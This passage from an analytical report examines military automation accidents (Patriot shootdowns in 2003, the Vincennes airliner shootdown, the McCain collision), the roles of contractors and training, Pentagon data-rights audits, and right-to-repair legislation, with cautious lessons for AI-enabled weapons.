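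The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors identified by a British board of inquiry. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The battery was operating alone and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The other factors were the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the aircraft's route, and misleading instructions about flying without IFF.

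The board thought the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may refer to different parts of the engagement, but the difference matters because a crew with a minute could call the neighbouring battery instead of just accepting or rejecting what is on the screen, which is about all they can do in ten seconds.

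Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the radar could lock on without any action by an operator when Patriot was in automated mode, and experts suspected from the start that this mode was at fault.

On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his ship (The Register, 2004). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a safety measure contributed. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could select a target but not shoot. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at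 battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

According to a commentary from CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, automation contributed to both crews' failure to understand the system. That describes the F/A-18 case well, since the tactical director did not know, or forgot, what the order would do. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knew what the system would do but could not tell that it had misclassified the aircraft. Better training on the controls would have helped the tactical director more than that crew, who mainly needed more information about the aircraft. The Army itself had also devised the confusing combination of standby launchers and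 automatic mode, which its units had been using for ten days at most.

### What the Army already knew

The Defense Science Board task force found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Its members were "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a robust fix. Ding attributes the technology to Raytheon and the lack of a fix to waterfall development. The task force's public summary mentions Raytheon only in a list of briefings, so it does not support the attribution to Raytheon. IFF also depends on equipment in both the battery and the aircraft. In the Tornado's case, the British board found that the battery's encrypted IFF equipment worked throughout and that the aircraft's did not, a fault that no update to Patriot could have repaired.

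Misclassification fits Ding's theory much better. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and that crews' training and procedures never included information about it. The developers kept looking for technical fixes, including more artificial intelligence, while users still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army therefore fielded a system with a known hazard, which is one of the ways accidents happen in Ding's theory.

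The task force also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. If the system had wrongly labelled one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five. The real error rate was evidently far lower, but the example shows why a system that seems reliable in a missile drill can be dangerous in crowded airspace.

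Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) overstates the contrast between the failure of a single battery's identification system in 2003 and a future AI error that would affect every unit running the same model. The British board said the battery misidentified the Tornado using generic criteria, which other batteries with the same software presumably had too.

### Hawley's research on Patriot crews

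Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory why operators had shown what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed knowledgeable people at the base and watched crews train.

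Hawley recounts that the team traced the problem back many years. Designers had automated what they could and left operators to "take care of" the rest, without checking whether people could do it. Patriot's culture then emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them with rote drills. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

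An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where there was much more that could be mistaken for a target. According to Hawley, the automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence the computer's decisions. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use this mode. The Army changed its mind because of Patriot's success in 1991, and over the following years it also reduced crews' experience and training.

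In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode. After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley is therefore an unusually well-informed witness, but he also has an interest in showing that his warning was right. Ding draws heavily on Hawley's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Better support comes from the British board, which also blamed firing doctrine and training, and from the Defense Science Board, which also wanted operators to have more control.

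Correcting these faults took far longer than the fifteen days at Dhahran. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units' operations, quickly took away their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in the war. This workaround had a serious drawback, since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission. The Army tested a major software upgrade in 2006. Hawley writes that conditions like those behind the 2003 shootdowns, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the upgrade demanded more of operators than the training standard provided, yet these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release it. By 2017 the Army had added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley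 reported that training was not substantially longer, and that similar incidents still happened in tests.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system, which protects ships, is similar. Like Patriot, it can identify a threat and fire at it without a person's approval, and people can step in to stop it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compared the two systems and found that the Army and Navy use them very differently. The paper studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

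Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The Navy prefers people to decide. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, even when the Aegis combat system could do it alone, and a Navy training manual from 1991 warned them that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create automation bias or reduce it.

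Their comparison is good evidence that the Army had a choice, but it does not isolate the effect of that choice. Aegis lets its users switch on separate automatic functions for querying an aircraft, identifying it and removing false tracks, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. A ship's team is also larger than the two-person crew that ran engagements from a Patriot van. The Navy's approach might not have saved the Tornado. Under its manual, crews were to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer an IFF query, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner even though the system had supplied accurate data.

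### What Raytheon decided and what the Army decided

Poor training explains much of what happened in 2003. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. The British board's finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado is evidence against this view, at least if the Patriot crew really had a minute. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have gotten the Patriot crew killed. Training also could not have supplied the communications equipment they lacked.

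The Army's preference for automatic mode explains the shootdown of the F/A-18 better than that of the Tornado, because the Patriot crew launched the missile at the Tornado themselves. Kahn and colleagues note that some of the incidents happened in semi-automatic mode, with a person confirming the engagement. Taking Patriot out of automatic mode would therefore not have been enough to prevent such incidents if crews still approved whatever it recommended.

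Normal accidents theory, which attributes accidents to unforeseen interactions, also best explains the F/A-18 shootdown, as Ding concedes. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, which would have been hard to discover during development. Hawley calls such incidents normal accidents, although he had predicted them in 1992. These views are compatible because he claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error automation will cause, not when the errors will happen.

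That leaves the contractor. The public record divides the main decisions roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Adapt the automatic mode from Safeguard | The contractor's engineers, with the Army accepting the result |
| Leave recorders off and run batteries for days in 1991 | The Army |
| Write the 1991 correction and the vague warning | The Army's Project Office |
| Keep fielding software that misclassified targets | Raytheon and several Army offices |
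| Make automatic mode the default | The Army |
| Reduce crews' training and experience | The Army |
| Operate a battery before its communications equipment arrived | The Army |
| Combine automatic mode with launchers on standby | Army commanders |

Raytheon's share of the responsibility is largest in the design. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Hawley blames misclassification on the prime contractor, the Army's developers, trainers and testers, and his own profession. He does not suggest that Raytheon hid the fault from the Army, whose own tests had revealed it. Raytheon staff were also sometimes close to the fighting. The Register quotes a witness who remembered a Raytheon technician bursting through the door of a Patriot site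 and shouting, "Don't shoot!"

The public record may understate Raytheon's role. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and Ding points out that military officers usually run accident inquiries and tend to avoid examining how the Pentagon bought the system. He says Raytheon followed the waterfall model. Hawley agrees that waterfall development did harm, but attributes it to Pentagon programme offices, whose schedule and spending targets left little time or money for a redesign. A government laboratory with the same targets would have faced the same pressure.

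Campaigners now use a broader version of Ding's argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls the risks of brittle and opaque weapons "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and argues that fielding a system largely settles the conditions for overseeing it. Patriot supports the claim about design better than the claim about oversight. Its automatic mode was a poor fit from the beginning, but oversight changed after the system was fielded. The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode and later made it the default. After the shootdowns, the Air Force changed who could approve a shot long before a software correction was ready.

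## Accident investigations: the USS Vincennes and the USS John S. McCain

In two US Navy accidents, the crews misread equipment that was working as designed, whereas in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, the computer had misidentified the aircraft. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died. The electronics company RCA was the prime contractor for Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, and Northrop Grumman had the contract for the McCain's steering controls. The Navy mostly blamed the crews, but Ding's *Machine Failing* traces both accidents to how the Navy and its contractors developed the software.

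### What Aegis displayed

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, after his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's data tapes that the aircraft had climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it.

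Rogers and his senior officers relied on four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every aircraft and ship as a symbol on a map, with its course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time. Officers had to read altitude from a small console readout, which did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare readings from different moments and work out the change "in their heads, on scratch pads, or on a calculator", according to a 1989 magazine article that Ding quotes.

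One enlisted sailor, the tactical information coordinator, kept announcing that the plane was losing 1,000 feet per mile. At its closing speed of five to six miles a minute, that would have been a dive of at least 5,000 feet a minute. Fogarty's team never found a fully satisfactory explanation for these reports. The medical experts it consulted suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject evidence against one. Ding cites later research that attributes the error to information overload and awkward displays instead. For example, the crew may have misread the decreasing distance to the plane as its altitude.

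Another possible explanation involves track numbers, the labels that a radar system gives to the objects it follows. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was also tracking the airliner and sharing its data. The Aegis computer matched the two ships' tracks, replaced the airliner's number, 4474, with the Sides' number, 4131, and then reused 4474 for a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* calls this reply true, "but for the wrong aircraft". Ding argues that Aegis should at least have alerted the operator to the change, but he treats this account, which comes from a 1992 thesis, as possible rather than proven. The executive summary of Fogarty's report says the airliner received number 4131 within seconds of detection and mentions no change. The mix-up also does not easily explain why the coordinator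 repeated his warning so often, although it could have made the warning more convincing.

The ship's identification equipment could mislead its operator in a similar way. It sent a coded query and listened for replies from a distance that the operator had chosen. When he selected an aircraft, this setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The operator had set the distance to that of Bandar Abbas, where he picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used, possibly from a military plane on the ground, and he then reported the airliner as an F-14.

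### The indicator that RCA left out

Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He wanted the display to include an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming at my boss" about it.

Jaffe acknowledged that his managers had some good reasons to refuse. The display had little room, and more information could overwhelm its users. The radar's beam was also too tall to measure height precisely, and errors in height can cause large errors in the rate of change. If each reading could be wrong by 500 feet, two readings ten seconds apart could give a rate that was wrong by 6,000 feet a minute, enough to make a climb look like a dive. Taking the readings a minute apart would cut the maximum error to 1,000 feet a minute, but the crew would have to wait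 longer for the rate.

Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. According to Jaffe, RCA wrote a requirements document and sent it to the Navy, whose representatives came back for "one meeting of a few hours". They were senior officers from the project office who had never operated such systems. The Navy's software standard at the time also limited how much designers and users could revise the specification together. Part of the distance between developers and operators was therefore inside the Navy, between its project office and its sailors, and a different contractor would have had the same problem. RCA had hired somebody with the right combat experience, but his managers overruled him.

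After the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. This was close to what Jaffe had wanted more than a decade earlier. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### How much the Vincennes crew could have known

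Crowe nevertheless found that Aegis had "performed as designed", and there is a serious case that the crew was at fault. The readouts were correct, but the officer whom Rogers trusted to assess air threats did not check the one directly in front of him. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft gradually climbing and judged it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

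General George Crist, who headed the US command for the Middle East, thought a quick look at the readout would have shown that the plane was climbing. One reading cannot show a trend, but the coordinator had put the plane's earlier altitude at about 11,000 feet, so a reading of 12,000 or 13,000 would have been hard to reconcile with a steep dive. The crew could have caught the mistake with the displays they had, though an indicator like Jaffe's would have made it much easier to catch.

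Even then, Rogers might have fired. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports determined that decision, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. Crist reviewed the same evidence and wrote that the last altitude report "may have been pivotal".

### The McCain's steering controls

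In 2008, the Navy announced its contract with Northrop Grumman for the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System. On the McCain, sailors used the system's touch screens to steer and to control the propellers. They could transfer either task between stations, including the helm, where a sailor steers, and the lee helm beside it, which can control the propellers.

In its normal, computer-assisted modes, the McCain's steering system had a safeguard that prevented one station from taking over the steering by accident. The backup manual mode removed this safeguard. The ship's commander, Alfredo Sanchez, had got used to running the system in backup mode, partly because he had not understood some of its automated functions during sea trials. Two other captains had also advised him to use backup mode. He switched to it about an hour before the collision.

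The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the accident. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reproduces its 27 findings, which give this sequence:

| What happened | What the bridge team understood |
|---|---|
| While moving control of the propellers to the lee helm, a sailor moved the steering there too | The helmsman thought that the steering had failed |
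| Nobody gave the right rudder needed to hold the course, and the ship began turning left | The team was trying to recover steering that it had never lost |
| The two throttles were not linked, so an order to slow down reduced only the left propeller, which tightened the turn | Nobody was watching the lee helmsman or noticed the mismatch |
| A station at the stern took over and briefly turned the rudder left | The team had lost track of the overall situation |

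Pressing one emergency button on the console would have restored steering control of the USS John S. McCain and probably prevented the collision. According to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, the ships collided within three minutes of the McCain's sudden turn.

The NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. Mechanical throttles, it reasoned in a passage quoted by Naval Technology, let a sailor see or feel whether both levers are moving together. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and training had not ensured that the crew could do it. The bridge team, especially the lee helmsman, was also acutely fatigued.

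### The Navy's case against the McCain's crew

In its first report, the Navy blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" (quoted in USNI News, *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report*, 2017). Three of Sanchez's officers had recommended bringing in extra, specialised watch teams in good time, but he disregarded them. He then had the controls rearranged in one of the world's busiest waterways. Other crews had used the same system for years without a major incident, according to gCaptain, so a competent crew could evidently manage it. Sanchez pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, as Professional Mariner reported.

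This is a good argument that the crew could have avoided the collision, but much of the evidence for it also suggests that the Navy was at fault. The same report found that nobody on the bridge, including the commanding officer, had been properly trained to use the console after a loss of steering. When an entire team lacks a basic skill, the organisation that trained it is probably responsible. Singapore's investigators found that several of the sailors on watch had come from another warship with "significantly different" steering controls, and that nobody had made up for the difference.

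The safety record of other ships is also weaker evidence of a good design than it seems, because crews can avoid accidents for a long time by working around a problem, and the designers may never hear about it. In a separate Navy review that *Machine Failing* describes, operators said that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid changing the rudder by accident. They also ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to interpret. Sanchez's use of backup mode was a workaround too, and it removed the safeguard that his crew later needed.

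Ding emphasises the NTSB's finding on design. But in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB identified the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the use of backup mode only as a contributing factor. A better interface and better training could each plausibly have prevented the collision, so the two explanations do not really compete.

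The contractor's share of the blame is hard to determine. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw Navy shipbuilding programmes, said in 2019 that no particular specification covered bridge design and that shipbuilders influenced it heavily. If so, a contractor could deliver a confusing bridge without violating any requirement. The Navy had its own experts on human factors, the study of how people use equipment, but did not consult them when it modernised the system.

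### The return to physical throttles

After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Galinis called the results "eye-opening" and conceded that the Navy had made the helm control system on these destroyers "overly complex", according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). In August 2019, the Navy planned to begin refitting destroyers within 18 to 24 months and scheduled the first installation for summer 2020. It kept Northrop Grumman to simplify the touch screens and add physical throttles.

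The refit has been slow. A Navy engineering centre in Philadelphia trained crews from the USS Mitscher and the USS Mahan on the new throttles in November 2022, according to Sullivan's (2023) *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*. In a later article with almost the same title, Sullivan (2023) reported that the USS Fitzgerald was still waiting for the new version in May 2023, five years and nine months after the McCain collision, and was due to get it the following year. The Army's 1991 Patriot correction reached Dhahran fifteen days after the Israeli data arrived, but it was only software, whereas the throttles needed new hardware, contracts, tests and time in port. In the meantime, the NTSB recommended keeping destroyers in the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies.

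The Navy has also begun writing its own ship-control software. Engineers in Philadelphia developed a system for aircraft carriers, and the government designed and owns the source code. On the newest class of carriers, it replaces a system that failed to meet the standards the Navy set after the collisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *New Ford-Class Carrier Control System Passes Navy's Preliminary Assessment* (2022). In May 2025 the USS Delbert D. Black became the first destroyer whose crew trained on the Navy's system, according to Ell's *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (2025). Companies still do some of the work, and in August 2026 the Philadelphia centre awarded Noblis MSD about $19 million for engineering support on ship-control systems, according to GovContractFinder's *Ship Navigation and Ship Control System Engineering Support*.

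Ding wrote in 2024 that he had seen no evidence of sailors shaping the redesign, but the Navy's articles contain some. The crews who trained in 2022 gave daily feedback, which the centre said was essential to future releases, and an officer from the Fitzgerald said that the new software included her crew's requests. However, Navy staff wrote these articles, and the sailors were commenting on a nearly finished product, which is late by Ding's standard unless the next release comes soon. The Navy has resisted giving users a bigger role elsewhere. In 2026 it rejected a recommendation from GAO, Congress's audit office, that organisations representing its fighting forces should always take part in planning tests.

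### What accident investigations can show

The Patriot, Vincennes and McCain investigations are good evidence of how those particular accidents happened. Fogarty's team could reconstruct every button press by the Vincennes' operators. Such detailed evidence rules out some simple explanations, such as a radar failure on the Vincennes or a broken rudder on the McCain.

These cases cannot show how often contractors' software causes accidents, or whether government teams would do better. Researchers chose them because something had gone wrong. If 95 percent of US military systems came from contractors who consulted users late, three accidents picked at random would all involve such systems about 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), even if the arrangement had no effect on safety. To measure an effect, researchers would also need to know about the systems that worked. Ding includes one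 success, the Air Force's in-house planning software for the 2021 Kabul evacuation, but acknowledges that this case covers a single mission.

Inquiries also seldom look into procurement. Ding found that the official Vincennes report mentions Rogers more than 70 times in 153 pages and never names RCA. An expert on military accidents told him that investigation boards want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Fogarty also relied on the Navy's own Aegis programme office for much of the technical analysis. Even the NTSB, which is independent of the Navy, does not name Northrop Grumman in any of its 27 findings on the McCain. A company's absence from a report doesn't show that it was blameless, and researchers have to rely on interviews and press reports for the history of a design.

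Those sources are vulnerable to hindsight. Jaffe spoke to Ding in 2023, nearly half a century after the argument with his boss. Engineers on a large project ask for many features, and an accident makes one of the rejected requests look obviously right. Evidence from before an accident is more reliable. Auditors from the General Accounting Office finished their interviews about Aegis testing four months before the shootdown. They found that RCA's test site was on land and could not fire missiles, and that crews in tests at sea could guess roughly when a threat would come and from which direction.

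Ding's four cases are also all American. He explains that he chose them because he needed access to archives and to people willing to talk. A military that buys software differently, or punishes officers who report problems, might have different kinds of accidents.

### Which lessons apply to AI

None of these systems used machine learning, so any lesson for AI is an inference. The most relevant lessons concern displays and controls, which AI products also need. A platform such as Maven, which merges data from many sources, could repeat the track-number problem if it attached a correct report to the wrong object. An operator who moves between units with different versions of a model may be as poorly prepared as the sailors who joined the McCain from another ship. The Sides' captain kept quiet because he assumed that a more advanced system must have better information, and people could easily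 make the same assumption about AI.

Crowe noted that Aegis was not designed to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, so people had to decide whether Flight 655 was a fighter. A modern classifier could suggest the type itself. It might have recognised the airliner from its steady climb, or labelled it an F-14 because of the stray code. With the F-14 label, displaying "ascending" would have helped only if the crew were willing to overrule the classifier.

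Investigators would also find it harder to say what had gone wrong if an AI system were involved. The Vincennes' tapes showed that the altitude data were right, which narrowed the search to the display and the people reading it. Records from an AI system might show the model's inputs and recommendations without explaining how one led to the other. A finding that the system "worked as specified" would be less informative, because nobody can fully specify how a trained model should behave.

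An AI company can also send out a new model much faster than the Navy can refit a destroyer, so the delay in refitting the throttles is a poor guide to how long AI repairs will take. But a retrained model, unlike a mechanical throttle, may not work the same way on every voyage.

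## Audits and test reports: who can inspect and repair the software

Auditors examine the contracts that accident investigators tend to leave out. They can find out who holds a system's drawings and code, how long a crew waits for a repair, and what the military pays for it. But most of their public work on repair is about aircraft, ships and vehicles. For new AI-enabled systems, some of the most useful evidence comes from a leaked Army memo and press reports about tests that went wrong.

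### Five programmes that depended on their suppliers

GAO's 2025 review of technical data rights covered five weapon programmes, each of which relied on a single supplier for some of its maintenance. GAO chose programmes with known data problems, so the results do not show how common such problems are.

| Programme | What the military lacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighter | Rights to certain radio-frequency cables, which it had sought for over a decade | Maintenance crews took cables from grounded aircraft |
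| F-35 fighter | Technical data for repairing serious corrosion | Crews waited for contractors, who had too few people |
| Littoral Combat Ship | Rights to many parts and repairs, and special tools for the engines | A broken crane motor waited two and a half weeks for the manufacturer |
| Stryker armoured vehicle | Unlimited rights to data on the base vehicle | The Army signed a support contract without competition, for about $534 million over five years |
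| Virginia-class submarine | Rights to data on certain components | Manufacturers' schedules determined repair dates, and crews sometimes took parts from another submarine |

For the crane repair, the Navy was using a private ship-repair company that would not complete the work without the original manufacturer present. Shipyard officials considered two and a half weeks quick. Manufacturers take jobs in the order they arrive, and the Navy cannot move contracted work from one ship to another that needs it more. A software vendor with many customers may create a similar problem, because it decides whose fault to fix first.

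The F-35 is the closest of the five to a modern AI platform because its current technical data are on the contractor's computers. Officials receive copies that are often out of date by the time they review them, and they have to pay for access to the contractor's systems to see the latest version. GAO recommended in 2014 that the programme write an intellectual property strategy, and the programme released one in July 2025.

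The same auditors had found in 2023 that more than 10,000 F-35 components were waiting for repair. They gave several reasons, including the slow opening of military repair depots and a lack of training and technical data, so better data rights would have removed only part of the backlog. Congress has taken up GAO's recommendations on the F-35's technical data and its contractors' incentive fees in Section 154 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026, text of 8 December).

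### Data that the military already owns

Sometimes maintenance crews lack data because the military has lost track of rights it bought, rather than because a contractor is withholding the data. The Air Force built a software tool to search its old contracts, and the F-15 programme used it to find that the government already had full rights to a troublesome part. The tool then ran into funding problems, and by February 2025 individual programmes could no longer use it. GAO warned that a programme with poor records may buy the same rights twice.

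The volume of data makes good records hard to keep. One contract to fit a new gun system to the Stryker vehicle produced at least 1,274 deliveries of data. On the F/A-18, two officials check 5 percent of the items in each delivery and send the whole delivery back if they find an error. They reject about 80 percent of deliveries because the contractor has put the wrong markings on documents. Wrong markings can restrict who may see or share the documents.

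Most of the documents may be marked correctly despite that rejection rate. In a delivery of 200 documents, officials check ten. If 15 percent of the documents had wrong markings, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent. But a crew that needs one of the documents still has to wait, and officials said that corrections sometimes take months or years.

The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) found similar problems. According to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Flags Gaps in Air Force’s Data License Use*, the Air Force generally wrote data rights into its contracts, but its practices and records varied between programmes, and it did not require programme staff to train in data rights. The inspector general concluded that the Air Force could not be reasonably sure of getting the rights it intended to buy.

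A right to inspect AI software is of little use without staff who can inspect it. An office that can sample only one document in twenty will struggle to review code that a company changes every week. AI may help with the reading. The Air Force's T-7 trainer programme hired a small business to build an AI tool that checks deliveries against the contract. Officials thought the tool was promising, but the programme decided not to buy it because the aircraft was too early in development to benefit fully.

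### When a buyer can get the rights

The Pentagon itself caused some of these shortages. It used to prefer that contractors maintain weapons, so it needed to buy less data. Programme officials have the most bargaining power before they choose a supplier, but they can't yet be sure what they will need twenty years later. If they ask for too much, the price rises or companies refuse to bid.

The difficulty extends well beyond the five programmes. The Pentagon surveyed more than 200 programmes with weapons already in service. Half of those that replied had gaps in their data or rights that obstructed competitive purchasing or in-house maintenance. Most had been unable to remove the obstacles, and nearly half did not consider the price of the missing data fair and reasonable. These are the buyers' own judgements, and the sellers might describe the negotiations differently.

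The Stryker programme shows how much competition helps the military get data rights. For years, the programme tried and failed to get unlimited data rights to the base vehicle from its manufacturer. When the same office later held a competition to fit a new gun system to the vehicle, it gave better ratings to bidders who offered more data rights, so a company could lose the contract by refusing. The office got a complete data package.

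The F/A-18 programme used its last order of aircraft to negotiate a compromise over data. The government may share some of the data freely. For other data, the contractor gets the first chance at work involving a major new part or a critical safety item, and the government may pass the data to a competitor if the contractor declines. A few officials may view 20 especially sensitive specifications on request. An AI contract could copy this arrangement, for example by letting a few government engineers examine a model's training records but not share them with a rival company.

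GAO measured access, cost and delay fairly well for these programmes, although it relied heavily on interviews and did not compare repair times with those of similar programmes that had better rights. Its examples of delay all involve physical parts. The maintenance staff and officials it interviewed could describe a missing drawing or an expensive contract, but they were not well placed to judge whether a pilot understood a display. Audits of this kind rarely measure operator understanding, and a programme could satisfy all of GAO's recommendations while its operators still misread the system.

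### Eight months or four hours

In 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants to give the military broader repair rights, sent written questions to General Bradford Gering, the Marine Corps' second-ranking officer. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports his answers. Repairing a control panel in the driver's compartment of an amphibious vehicle takes about eight months through a contractor, but Gering wrote that a trained Marine could do it in about four hours.

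The eight months cover the whole time the vehicle's crew waits, while the four hours cover only the hands-on work. Gering also gave a better comparison, saying that the full repair would take less than a month if the Marines had access to an original part. That is still about eight times faster, but it suggests that even an in-house repair would consist mostly of waiting for a part.

His other example is a mast for a satellite antenna. A replacement from the manufacturer can cost $5,644.37 and take more than seven months, but Marines designed one that they can build in ten hours for $10. That figure almost certainly excludes their wages and design time. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* includes a similar example from Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, whose team scanned a part that the vendor sells for $14,000 and, after 43 days, printed a prototype for $3,000 that he said was also stronger. However,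 the Army has not yet approved a part for use when it is only a prototype, and the team needed the 43 days to work around the missing data.

Gering and Driscoll presumably chose examples that support their case well, so the savings may not be typical. The examples do show that a contract can slow a simple repair. The price comparison means little for software, because copying a corrected program costs almost nothing, but the wait could be just as bad if only one company is allowed to open the code and its engineers are busy.

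### The right-to-repair bills

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to settle these disputes through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Both chambers included a right to repair in their versions for fiscal 2026, and the White House publicly supported it, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress’ final defense bill*. The provision would have required contractors to give the Pentagon the technical data it needs for its own repairs. Negotiators for the two chambers then removed most of it, according to Defense Daily's *‘Right To Repair’ Reforms Mostly Stripped From Final FY ‘26 NDAA*. Roll Call attributes the removal to the contractors' lobbyists.

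The sponsors tried again for fiscal 2027. In a House committee, Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, offered an amendment. It would give the Pentagon "government purpose rights" by default, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). These rights let the government use data itself and share them with other companies working for it, but those companies cannot use the data for their own commercial sales. A contractor that wanted tighter restrictions would have to show why it needed them.

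Warren and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, wrote the Senate version, which has the same default. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, it would also let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions. Roll Call reports that the measure would penalise companies that falsely claim restrictions, and would let the military hire firms other than the original manufacturer for repairs during a war.

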